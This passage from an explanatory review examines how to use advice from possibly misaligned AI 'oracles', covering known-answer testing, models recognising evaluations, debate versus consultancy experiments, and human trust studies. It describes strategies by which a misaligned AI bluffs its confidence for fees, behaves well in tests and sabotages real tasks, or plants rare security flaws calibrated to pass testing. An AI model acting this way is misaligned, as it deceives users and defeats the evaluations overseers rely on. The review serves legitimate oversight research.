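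Better information can also help. Morris shows that even a bad adviser could tell the truth about the first decision if she had perfect information and cared enough about the second, and if the decision maker treated any wrong answer as proof that she was bad. The same incentive makes the anti-aligned oracle tell the truth when the second stake is more than twice the first.

### AI agents that overstate their confidence

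An AI agent that earns a fee for each task has a reason to exaggerate its chance of success. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task herself or pay an agent to try it. The agent knows whether it will probably succeed or probably fail, and reports high or low confidence. The user doesn't know how honest or capable the agent is, and she sees its results only on the tasks she gives it.

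Always reporting honestly is not an equilibrium in their two-round game. If the user expected honest reports, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. The agent could then claim to be confident about a task it would probably fail, and collect the fee without damaging its reputation for honesty.

A good reputation makes it easier to bluff. If the user would still trust the agent after a failure, the agent claims high confidence every time. If one failure would end her trust, an agent that cares enough about future fees bluffs only some of the time. The agent may also claim low confidence in a task it could do well, but only if the user thinks the agent is less than 50% likely to be honest. She may then treat a claim of low confidence as a better sign than a claim of high confidence.

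Arghal and colleagues tested how an actual AI system would behave by putting a language model in the agent's place and giving it the true probability of success for each task. The model claimed high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. It bluffed less than the theory predicts. In situations where the best strategy was to claim high confidence every time, it did so on only 72% of the tasks it would probably fail. Its estimates suggest that this was because it underestimated the chance that a confident report would win the task, which it put at 68% when the simulated user was certain to accept.

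The model also overstated its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and about 19 points inside it. Inside the game, its confidence was also a poorer guide to which answers were right. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

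Arghal and colleagues calculate that, because of this behaviour, a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent bluffs, she could not recover about 71% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. These figures come from a simulated user who updates by Bayes' rule, not from people.

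The agent wants fees and doesn't care whether the user succeeds, except where failure would damage its reputation. An anti-aligned agent would be more dangerous, because it would most want to win the tasks it expected to fail. With a fee-seeking agent, greater ability reduces the harm, since more of its confident reports are true. If every agent were strategic, a user who believed their reports would do better without them unless at least 64% of the agents were highly able. Even if all the agents were highly able, she would lose 36% of the gain from honest reports.

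## Testing the oracle with questions whose answers are known

A good record is weak evidence of alignment if an anti-aligned oracle can earn it by giving good advice on small decisions, then exploit it by giving bad advice on a large one. The advisee can mix its real questions with test questions whose answers it already knows. A chess player, for example, could ask about endgames with so few pieces that computers have solved them. A bad answer to a test does no harm, so an anti-aligned oracle has a reason to answer badly only if it thinks the question might be real.

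Suppose that an aligned oracle never fails a test, and that an anti-aligned one fails each test independently with probability d. By Bayes' rule, after the oracle has passed n tests in a row, the probability that it is aligned is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)^n).

If the prior probability of alignment, p, is 0.5 and an anti-aligned oracle's chance of failing each test, d, is 0.2, such an oracle has about an 11% chance of passing ten tests, so ten passes raise the probability of alignment to about 0.90. If d were 0.02, it would take 109 passes to reach 0.90. If an anti-aligned oracle would recognise every test and answer it correctly, d is zero and the posterior stays at p however many tests the oracle passes. The passes then show that the oracle can answer well, but give no evidence about whether it is aligned.

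### An oracle that cannot tell which question is real

The anti-aligned oracle chooses d. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) work out what a misaligned AI would choose if it couldn't tell a test from a real task. In their model, a person puts an AI through simulated tasks before deciding whether to give it the real one. The AI knows the rules, but it forgets each task as soon as it is over, and every task looks the same. It therefore has to behave well with the same probability each time.

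Suppose the person gives the AI the real task only if it behaved well in every test. A misaligned AI that always behaves badly never gets the real task, and one that always behaves well gets it but does what the person wants. Its best plan is to behave well some of the time. The tests will then often expose it, which Chen and colleagues call the screening effect. If they don't, it may still behave well in the real task, which they call the disciplining effect.

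The AI in this model acts for itself, but the reasoning also applies to an oracle whose advice the advisee must either follow unchecked or ignore. For an anti-aligned oracle facing n tests, their solution implies that it gives good advice with probability

n / (n + 1) × L / (G + L).

The second fraction is the threshold for following a suggestion that can't be checked. The more harm an anti-aligned oracle could do with one piece of bad advice, the more good advice it is willing to risk giving for a chance to do that harm.

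The table applies this to the even chess position, where G and L are both 45 percentage points, with p at 50%. Each test is a practice game that the oracle can't distinguish from the real one. After each test, the advisee can tell whether the oracle helped or sabotaged the advisee's play.

| Tests | Chance that an anti-aligned oracle passes them all | Probability of alignment if the oracle passes | Average gain from having the oracle |
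|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 0 points |
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 19.7 points |
| 2 | 11% | 90% | 21.7 points |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 22.2 points |

Knowing the oracle's type for certain would be worth 22.5 points, so a single test that the oracle can't recognise as a test provides most of that value. Lopsided stakes require more tests, as in the winning position, where L is more than nine times G. An anti-aligned oracle would still pass ten tests there 14% of the time.

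With enough tests, the advisee does as well as if it knew the oracle's type. It gains p·G on average, which is less than the G it would gain from an oracle certain to be aligned. Chen and colleagues show that a person can get the full G only if even the misaligned AI would rather behave well in the real task than never be given it. An anti-aligned oracle doesn't meet this condition, because it would rather be ignored than give good advice that the advisee follows.

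A misaligned AI with milder goals can still be worth using. Suppose the person gains 1 from good behaviour and loses 1 from bad, while the misaligned AI gains 3 by behaving badly in the real task and loses 1 by behaving well. The AI will then accept the real task even if it has to behave well almost 75% of the time. The person could run many tests and promise to use any AI that behaves well in just under 75% of them. A misaligned AI would meet that standard, and the person would gain about 0.5 on average by using it.

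This works only if the person can be held to the promise. If a misaligned AI is worth using, the person would be tempted to use it even after it failed, and an AI that expected this would have no reason to behave. Without a binding promise, the person can get at most p·G.

### What the tests require

The result requires an oracle that forgets. Developers can run many copies of an AI in parallel or reset it after each task, but nobody can do this to a human adviser. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that an agent must forget earlier simulations to remain unsure whether it is in one.

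If the advisee always sets ten tests, an oracle with a memory knows that the eleventh question is real. The advisee could instead choose the number of tests at random, say from 0 to 99. An anti-aligned oracle would then do best to give bad advice immediately, which would expose it 99 times out of 100. But one time in 100, the advisee would have to follow an oracle that it had never tested. If p is below the threshold, the advisee would rather break its own rule, and an anti-aligned oracle that foresees this will wait before giving bad advice. Chen and colleagues prove that when the oracle remembers and the advisee can't commit to a rule, the advisee can do no better with tests than by deciding on p alone.

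The advisee also needs tests that look real, have no real consequences, and have answers it can grade. Chen and colleagues say that mathematical proofs are easy to grade, but long-term planning may not be. An advisee consults an oracle because the oracle knows more, so the questions the advisee can grade may be easier than the ones it needs help with. The oracle could then recognise the tests by how easy they are.

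The model also ends when the person rejects the AI. A misaligned AI might behave worse in tests if it expected the person to replace it with another AI that had the same goals, because it would then lose less by getting caught.

### When passing says nothing about later conduct

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) explains how easily these conditions can fail. Chen and Ghersengorin also worked on this paper, so it qualifies their earlier result rather than independently criticising it.

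Its example is a coding assistant that might deliberately write code with security flaws. A company thinks the assistant is 50% likely to be misaligned, gives it 1,000 tests, and will use it 10,000 times if it passes them all. If misaligned assistants planted a flaw in 1% of tasks regardless of the circumstances, an assistant that passed every test would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misaligned.

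A strategic assistant would be more careful. Suppose it can't tell tests from real work and loses nothing by writing good code. Its best strategy is then to plant a flaw in about one task in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing every test. By Bayes' rule, passing raises the probability of alignment only from 50% to 73%. More tests would hardly raise that probability further, but they would make the flaws rarer. With the current number of tests, a misaligned assistant that passes will plant about ten flaws in 10,000 uses. An anti-aligned oracle is easier to catch because it loses something by giving good advice, which limits how much good advice it is willing to give.

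If the assistant recognises every test, it can write perfect code in all 1,000 tests and insert a flaw in every real task. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced the cars' emissions during the tests.

Partial recognition can be just as bad. Suppose the oracle never recognises a test but sometimes notices something that could appear only in a real question, such as a live news report that the advisee couldn't have faked. It can give good advice whenever it is unsure and bad advice only when it is certain. It will pass every test, and more tests won't help. If it recognises real questions with probability q, this plan does the advisee net harm whenever q·L is greater than (1 − q)·G, or

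q > G / (G + L).

In the even chess position, the oracle would have to recognise more than half of real games, but in the bridge example, where L is 49 times G, recognising just over 2% of real questions would be enough. Tests are therefore least reliable when the advisee has the most to lose. Chen and colleagues show that when the clues are less conclusive, enough tests will still expose a misaligned AI, as long as every clue that appears in the real task has some minimum chance of appearing in each test.

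Kovařík and colleagues add that a test can catch only the kinds of harm the grader can see. A misaligned assistant that could do some harm without risk of detection would always prefer that to behaving well. A chess oracle, for example, could pass the test by steering the advisee into level positions that are hard to play. Limiting what the AI can influence doesn't depend on catching it, and Fudenberg and Liang describe their approach as complementary to testing.

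### How well AI models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve AI models could tell evaluations from real use. It collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model several questions about which kind it was looking at. A model's score was the probability that it found a randomly chosen evaluation more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones.

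On some benchmarks, three of the strongest models labelled the transcripts as tests more than 83% of the time on average. But models also readily labelled real use as a test, so this result doesn't imply that d would be 17%. In a separate comparison using real coding sessions, six models answered "test" about half the time. An anti-aligned oracle this suspicious would miss about half of its chances to do harm.

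The oracle can choose how suspicious to be, so the score describes a trade-off between passing tests and exploiting real questions. As a rough illustration, suppose the oracle's suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for tests and real questions. With a score of 0.89, it could fail only 5% of tests and still give bad advice on about 54% of real questions. With a score of 0.76 and the same failure rate, it could give bad advice on about 26%. If d is 5%, passing ten tests raises the probability of alignment only from 50% to 63%.

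Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what these models would notice without being asked. But they assume that the models answered honestly, which an anti-aligned oracle might not do. Some of the tests were easy to spot. For example, one business task came with a warning that the final message would be graded, and two of three models took this as proof of an evaluation. An advisee could write more convincing tests, although a more capable oracle could also look for subtler clues.

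A model may have the information to recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models. A simple classifier trained on this activity distinguished test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale for every model. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that they would act on it.

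### When aligned oracles fail

If aligned oracles sometimes make mistakes, a failed test no longer proves that the oracle is anti-aligned. Suppose p is 50%, an aligned oracle fails 5% of tests, and an anti-aligned one fails 20%. After ten tests, the probability that the oracle is aligned is 85% if it has failed none, 54% if it has failed one, and 20% if it has failed two. An advisee that rejected any oracle that failed even one of the ten tests would reject an aligned one 40% of the time. With 100 tests, it would almost always reject an aligned oracle, so it should tolerate up to 11 failures.

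An anti-aligned oracle could also fail 5% of tests on purpose, and the advisee would then learn nothing from the number of failures. But if the oracle can't tell tests from real questions, it can give bad advice only 5% of the time. That bad advice may still do more damage than honest mistakes would, so the advisee should record how much harm each wrong answer would have done if the question had been real.

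### How much to pay for a test

In the even chess position with p at 50%, any set of tests is again worth at most 22.5 points. Suppose that an anti-aligned oracle fails each test with probability 0.2 and always sabotages the real game, while an aligned oracle never fails a test. Ten tests are then worth 20.1 points. The first is worth 4.5 points and the tenth only 0.6, because most anti-aligned oracles have already failed by then. If each test deducted half a point and the advisee had to choose the number of tests in advance, it should choose ten.

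If aligned oracles fail 5% of the time, the same ten tests are worth only 12.1 points, even if the advisee sensibly allows one failure. They are worth nothing if the oracle recognises all of them as tests.

Tests are also worthless if there are too few to change the decision. If p is 30% in the same position and aligned oracles never fail, passing three tests raises the probability of alignment to only 46%. The advisee would still ignore the oracle, and should therefore run at least four tests or none.

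## Hearing several oracles at once

An advisee that cannot tell which kind of oracle it has could ask several oracles the same question. Suppose that a prize is behind one of N doors, and that the advisee hears from one aligned oracle and k anti-aligned ones without knowing which is which. The aligned oracle names the right door, and each anti-aligned oracle names a different wrong one. The advisee then has k + 1 named doors and no reason to prefer any of them, so it finds the prize with probability

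1/(k + 1).

The advisee would do just as well with a single oracle drawn at random from the group, because that oracle would be aligned with probability 1/(k + 1). With ten doors and two enemies, for example, it wins a third of the time whether it hears one oracle or all three.

The enemies must avoid naming the same wrong door. If they did, an advisee that knows that only one oracle is aligned would open the door named by the third. If the enemies can't communicate and each picks one of the nine wrong doors at random, they will match one time in nine, which raises the advisee's chance of winning from 33% to about 41%. They can lower it to about 37% by each naming the right door one time in 19, because two matching answers are then as likely to be right as wrong. Preventing the oracles from communicating therefore helps the advisee only slightly.

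Counting votes works better when most of the oracles are aligned. If two out of three are aligned, both will name the right door, so an advisee that follows the majority will always win. If each of three oracles independently has a 60% chance of being aligned, following the majority in a game with two doors wins at least 64.8% of the time. But three copies of one AI model would probably all be aligned or all be anti-aligned, so three votes would be no more useful than one. In chess, aligned oracles might also split their votes among several good moves.

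### Using one oracle to check another

When at least half of the oracles are anti-aligned, hearing more of them helps mainly if their disagreement leads the advisee to something it can check. In the bridge example, one stress test chosen at random from the ten caught an anti-aligned oracle's flaw only 10% of the time.

Suppose the advisee has one oracle of each kind. One proposes a change to the bridge, and the other can object by naming a test that the new design would fail. If the anti-aligned oracle proposed the change, the aligned one can name a test that reveals the flaw. If the aligned oracle proposed it, the bridge will pass whatever test the anti-aligned one names. A single test is therefore enough to tell a good proposal from a bad one, unless the flawed design would pass all ten tests.

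Irving, Christiano and Amodei used a similar idea in 2018 when they proposed *debate*, a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge chooses between them. The method should favour the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### Deception Chess

In 2023, some amateur chess players tried a version of this problem with people as the oracles. In Deception Chess, a player received advice from three stronger players, one who wanted the player to win and two who wanted the player to lose. A random draw decided the advisers' roles, which the player did not know. The advisers argued about each move in an online chat, and each game had a limit of about three hours.

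The player won the first game but afterwards thought one of the liars was 70% likely to be the honest adviser. The liars had mostly suggested good moves in the first half of the game to gain trust, which left them few chances to exploit it. Still, one of them caused the player's first big mistake, and the honest adviser didn't see the problem in time. Later, the honest adviser recommended a bad queen move, and a liar who argued against it accidentally steered the player to the best move.

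Near the end, the honest adviser suggested a pawn move that led to a simple winning endgame. The player rejected it because it looked like a suspicious sacrifice. The honest adviser wondered afterwards whether moves that looked less suspicious would have been better suggestions. The liars also had to look honest. One kept recommending a king move that everybody else disliked, reasoning that an honest adviser wouldn't give in to people they knew were lying.

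In the second game, the player was a beginner and lost. One of the liars suggested capturing a rook with a knight, and the honest adviser called this a horrible blunder. The player was running out of time and took the rook, which lost the queen. After the game, the player was sure that the adviser who suggested this had been lying, but had not realised that there were two liars. The advisers could not discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general principles, and the honest one struggled to show why his suggestions were better.

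A related exercise used a single chess position and two advisers, one honest and one lying. The player could question both and tried bluffing them, but ended up 75% confident in the liar and chose a losing move. The honest adviser could have explained why the move lost, but the player never asked about the reply that refuted it.

These games are weak evidence about whether people can use suspect advice. The two full games produced one win and one loss, and nobody played comparison games without advisers or with only honest ones. In the first game, the player and advisers were so close in strength that the organisers couldn't find an opponent that would reliably beat the player and lose to the advisers. They used a chess program that made several simple mistakes, so the player might have won without advice. In the second game, the player was confused about chess notation and short of time,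 and might have lost even with three honest advisers. Oracles much stronger than these advisers would also be less likely to correct each other's mistakes by accident.

### One adviser or two opposed advisers

Researchers have run larger and better controlled experiments in which a judge chooses between two answers to a question. In *consultancy*, the judge hears from one adviser, whom the experimenters assign at random to argue for the right or wrong answer. In *debate*, the judge hears from two advisers assigned to opposite answers.

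Consultancy closely resembles the oracle problem with p at 50%, and debate resembles the case with one aligned oracle and one enemy. In either setup, a judge who knew nothing about the question and could check nothing would be right only half the time if the advisers lied as well as they could. To do better, the judge needs some evidence to check or an adviser who lies badly.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges had not read. The advisers, most of whom belonged to a university debating team, had the full story and could show the judge short quotes from it. Software marked these quotes as genuine, so a lying adviser could leave out evidence but not invent it. The researchers repeated the experiment with the language model GPT-4 as the adviser.

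In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories and verified quotes, but all their advisers were language models. They tested human and AI judges, and measured how well the judges did without advice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies.

| Study | Advisers | Judges | No advice | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
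|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 50% (chance) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate did better in every case except with GPT-4 in the earlier study, where the difference was too small to be meaningful. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers at the time, and judges who heard from it alone were right 87% of the time when it did so, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer. By contrast, human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

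An opponent helps mainly by bringing out evidence that a liar would hide. Michael and colleagues found that 52% of judges' mistakes with a single human adviser involved a failure to get key evidence out of a lying adviser. With two advisers debating, the honest one could quote that evidence, but 46% of the mistakes in debates involved an honest adviser who used the evidence poorly. Judges also missed clear arguments or ended the debate before the honest adviser could reply.

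### What happens as the advisers improve

The best argument for consulting opposed oracles is that making them more skilled may then help the advisee. Khan and colleagues made their AI advisers more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate when the advisers debated each other, because it helped the honest side more, but less accurate when they heard only one adviser, because it then helped liars more.

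This result may not apply to oracles in general. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer was right, and a judge who hadn't read the real story couldn't tell. Their models had also been trained in ways that encourage honesty, so a model actually trying to deceive might behave differently.

Letting the judge abstain can reduce the risk further. In one version of the debates, human judges were at least 75% confident in their answers to 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were correct. Similarly, an advisee with an acceptable baseline could ignore both oracles whenever their debate left it unsure.

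Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the benefits extended beyond reading stories. They used AI judges weaker than the advisers and added problems in mathematics, coding, logic and interpreting images. Judges were more accurate with debate than without advice when the advisers had a text that the judge couldn't see, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Stronger debaters still made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies.

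They also let the advisers choose which answer to defend. This is more like real life, where a knowledgeable adviser usually has some reason to prefer the right answer. Judges were still less likely to accept a wrong answer after a debate than after hearing from one adviser.

One criticism of these experiments is that assigning a single adviser to the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy look worse than it normally would. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised consultancy as a benchmark, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with a version in which nobody has to defend a falsehood. The criticism matters if we want to know how much debate would improve on an ordinary AI assistant, but an adviser that lies half the time is a reasonable test for an advisee that fears an anti-aligned oracle.

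### Debates without a text to quote

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) moved from fictional stories to factual claims on which people already had opinions. Debate again did better than consultancy for every type of judge. Human judges were correct about 70% of the time after a debate. AI judges did about as well, and those given human-like personas did better than the human judges.

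*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test with 507 people. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Neither copy had a hidden text from which to produce verified quotes.

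Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. This gain may overstate how much debate helped, because the judges who read debates started with more wrong answers to correct. They ended only about 9 percentage points ahead of the judges who had a single adviser, and about 8 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

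The judges in the story experiments did much better after a debate, with accuracies of up to 88%. The difference fits the idea that opposed advisers are most useful when they can point to evidence the judge can verify. But it doesn't prove that idea, because the studies also used different questions and judges, and the story judges had no strong opinions to overcome.

The judges' confidence was a partial guide to their accuracy. Among people who judged alone or before a group discussion, accuracy after a debate was 61.3% overall and 75% when they were at least 85% confident. Only 27.6% of the judgements were that confident, so an advisee who relied only on those would ignore most of the advice.

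Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could have been chance. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. An advisee that starts out wrong may therefore use the debate to find better arguments for its mistake.

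Several advisees can combine their judgements after hearing the same debate. When human judges voted in groups, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. Discussing the debate with one another did not help. In groups of three copies of an AI model, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to abandon it (25.8%) than a lone judge with the wrong answer was to correct it (17.7%). Groups of seven different AI judges with varied personas showed the opposite pattern.

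Training the advisers through debate might also make them more honest. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that training on debates makes models less likely to exploit flaws in how an AI judge scores them. But they describe another 2026 study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge while improving at mathematics. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* still lists reducing deception as future work.

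A large gap in ability may limit all of these methods. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2025 comparison of four oversight games found that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap between the supervisor and the supervised system, but that success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

### Telling an expert from a quack

A little knowledge of the subject can help an advisee choose between two advisers even if neither can offer evidence. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who must pick one of two speakers. The right answer is equally likely to be any number from −1 to 1. An expert knows it, a quack knows nothing about it, and both want the judge to pick them. The judge has her own estimate, which may be wrong by up to *e*, with every error in that range equally likely.

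Suppose e is 0.5 and the judge's estimate is 0.2. If one speaker says 0.6 and the other says −0.5, she can rule out −0.5 because it is more than 0.5 from her estimate. If the other speaker says −0.1 instead, both answers are plausible and she can't tell which speaker is the expert.

In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert always tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random. When both answers are plausible, the judge favours the more extreme one. If she tossed a coin instead, the quack would always choose a number near the middle, because numbers there are more likely to fall close to her estimate. With e at 0.5, an answer of 0 from the quack is plausible half the time, and an answer of 1 only a quarter of the time. The judge compensates by picking the quack 42% of the time when an answer of 0 is plausible and 83% of the time when an answer of 1 is, so either answer gives the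 quack a 21% chance of being picked.

More generally, the chance that the judge picks the quack is

½ × (e − e²/3).

This is 5% when e is 0.1, 21% when e is 0.5, and 33% when e is 1. The judge is therefore most likely to reach the exact answer with advice from an expert and a quack if she already knows a lot about the question.

The advice to favour extreme answers differs from Dworczak and Smolin's rule, which limits how far an extreme report can move the advisee, because the two models have different kinds of bad adviser. A quack who gives an extreme answer is likely to be caught, so an extreme answer that survives the judge's check deserves some reward. An anti-aligned AI uses extreme reports because they do the most harm.

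An anti-aligned oracle would also be much harder to catch than a quack, because it knows the truth and can choose a lie close to it. When e is 0.5, a false answer is plausible 90% of the time if it is 0.1 from the truth, and 50% of the time if it is 0.5 away. If the harm is proportional to the size of the error, and the judge chooses at random between plausible answers, the oracle does the most harm with an error of 0.5. A quack doesn't know enough to plan such a lie and doesn't want to harm the judge.

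Hörner and Onuchic also prove that a longer or more elaborate debate can't improve the judge's chance of picking the expert. The speakers in their model can only make claims, which the judge compares with her own estimate. In the story experiments, an honest debater could also quote a passage that the judge would never have found alone.

### Advisers who lie when they are ignored

A competing adviser may lie to attract the client's attention. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) studies two advisers who want a client to choose them as often as possible. In each round, the client chooses one adviser to place her bet on whether a lottery will come up black or white. Both advisers then see the same evidence and announce how likely they think each colour is. The client hears both announcements, but her bet follows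 the adviser she chose.

The adviser the client follows does best to stay close to the evidence, while the one she ignores does best to contradict it confidently and hope to get lucky. In the model, the client gives each adviser a weight that depends on how much confidence it placed in the winning colour. Suppose the adviser she follows has a weight of 80% and says that black has a 60% chance, while the other has a weight of 20% and says that white is certain. If white wins, the second adviser's weight rises to 61% and the client switches to it. A rational client would take into account that the second adviser might have been lucky.

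Kurvers and colleagues tested a milder version of this strategy in seven studies with 802 participants. Each participant or group chose between two computer-controlled advisers over 20 rounds. One adviser was always honest. The other was honest when chosen, but contradicted weak evidence when ignored. Its advice was never more likely to be right than the honest adviser's.

People increasingly chose the dishonest adviser as the rounds went on. This also happened when groups voted and when pairs discussed their choice, although in one of the studies the trend was too weak to be conclusive. People were generally most likely to switch advisers after losing a bet when the other adviser had recommended the winning colour, treating that adviser's luck as evidence of skill.

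These advisers wanted influence and did not care whether the client won. Choosing the dishonest one did no harm in the experiments, because it told the truth once the client had chosen it. An anti-aligned oracle could do the reverse, giving accurate advice while the advisee was committed to following another oracle, then lying once the advisee switched to it.

An anti-aligned oracle loses nothing by telling the truth to an advisee that has already decided to ignore it. When comparing several oracles' records, the advisee should therefore give little weight to good advice it had no chance of using.

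## How people judge advisers with hidden motives

The players in Deception Chess had one long game to work out which adviser was honest. Psychologists and economists have studied similar judgements over many short decisions, which lets them measure how much people trust an adviser and how quickly they change their minds.

### An adviser whose incentives change

*Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 16 pairs of men, each made up of a player and an adviser. The player bet about 200 times on whether a lottery would come up blue or green. A pie chart showed him the true odds: 55:45, 65:35 or 75:25 in favour of one colour. The adviser, who sat opposite, got a hint about the result, and the hint was right 80% of the time. He then held up a blue or a green card.

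The player gained a point for each correct bet and lost one for each mistake. He earned a bonus of 10 Swiss francs for finishing above 65 points and 20 francs for finishing above 115. The adviser earned 20 francs if the player finished between 35 and 50 points, and 10 francs if the player finished between 95 and 110. The adviser therefore had a reason to help at first and then to hold the player back. The researchers told the player that the adviser had his own incentives, which might change, but didn't say what they were.

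Four advisers helped throughout, and their advice was right 85% of the time. Nine helped until the player reached the range that paid them most, then misled him, and went back to helping if he left that range. Their advice was right 74% of the time. The other three tried to confuse the player from the start and were right 56% of the time. Only these three won the 20 francs. According to the theory, an adviser should give advice this close to random when the player knows the adviser is hostile. The players who faced these three mostly ignored the cards and used the pie chart.

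Over all 16 pairs, the advice was right 74% of the time and the players' bets 73%. Always betting on the larger slice of the pie would have been right 65% of the time. The players therefore did about as well as if they had followed every card, though the advisers would probably have misled such a trusting player more often.

In a second version of the game, the adviser wore a blindfold and picked cards from six decks. Each deck gave correct advice either 80% or 20% of the time, and the player could see which deck a card came from. A player who had learned which decks were accurate could have followed those, bet against the others, and won 80% of his bets. The players won 64%, no better than with the pie chart alone. They also gave the cards less weight than they gave to an adviser who might be deceiving them. The researchers hadn't told them that each deck's accuracy was constant, which made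 it harder to work out.

### A model of how trust changes

Diaconescu and colleagues compared twelve models of how the players made decisions. Each model paired one of four accounts of learning with one of three accounts of choice, in which the player used the advice, the pie chart or both. In the simplest account of learning, the player adjusted trust by a fixed fraction of each surprise. The best model was a *hierarchical Gaussian filter*, in which the player used both sources and estimated how quickly the adviser's intentions were changing. The researchers estimated a 78% chance that this model described a randomly chosen player, and no other model reached 5%.

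The model first tracks the adviser's *fidelity*, or current tendency to give accurate advice. This is a number *m* that can be positive or negative, and the player expects the next piece of advice to be right with probability

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

Next, the player combines this with the pie chart. If *c* is the chart's probability for the colour the adviser recommends, and *w* is the weight given to advice, the player's overall confidence in that colour is

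w·s + (1 − w)·c.

After seeing the result, the player changes m by a learning rate times the prediction error, which is 1 − s if the advice was right and −s if it was wrong. The learning rate rises when the player is unsure about the adviser or thinks the adviser's intentions are changing quickly. The player also updates this estimate of *volatility*, raising it when the adviser's behaviour changes more than expected.

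Suppose m is 1.1, so the player expects the advice to be right 75% of the time. The adviser recommends blue, but the pie chart shows only a 35% chance of blue. If the player gives the advice a weight of 0.39, the average in the experiment, their confidence in blue is 0.39 × 75% + 0.61 × 35%, or about 51%.

The lottery then comes up green, so the prediction error is −0.75. If the player thinks the adviser's intentions are stable, the learning rate might be 0.5, which lowers m to 0.725 and gives the next advice a 67% chance of being right in the player's view. If the player thinks the intentions change quickly, the learning rate might be 2, which lowers m to −0.4 and the expected accuracy to 40%. If the adviser recommends blue again with the same pie chart, the player's confidence in blue would be 48% in the first case and 37% in the second.

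Volatility also makes the player's choices less consistent. A player who is 37% confident in blue might bet on blue only 7% of the time if they think the adviser is stable, but 37% of the time if they think the adviser is very changeable. The researchers found no clear sign of this effect in the version with the blindfold.

Averaging the probabilities isn't optimal. By Bayes' rule, the player should multiply the odds. If the advice is equally reliable for both colours, 75% accuracy gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of blue, and the pie chart gives odds of 35 to 65. Multiplying these gives blue a 62% chance, so the player should follow the advice. Under the averaging model, the same choice is nearly a toss-up.

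More seriously, the model treats changes in the adviser's intentions as chance events, so an adviser that plans its betrayal can exploit it. Suppose the player starts with no opinion and a learning rate of 0.5. Ten correct pieces of advice raise the expected accuracy of the next one from 50% to 83%, even if the adviser has been waiting for a large bet before it lies. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out what the player believes about the adviser's beliefs. The model may describe how people learn about an adviser, but an advisee facing an anti-aligned oracle shouldn't learn the same way.

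### Whether the task measures individuals

If the task reliably identified people who are easy to mislead, it could help choose people to deal with suspect advisers. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) tested its reliability by giving it to 39 healthy people twice, two weeks apart. The participants saw videos of advisers from an earlier game and made 153 choices. The advice was consistently helpful for about the first 35 choices, and then its helpfulness changed rapidly.

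The researchers used a measure of reliability that is 1 if each person gets the same score both times and close to 0 if the differences between people don't last. Reliability was 0.61 for overall accuracy but below 0.5 for most measures, including the weight people gave to advice. For the setting that controls how strongly volatility affects learning, it was 0.04, or 0.40 without four unusually influential participants.

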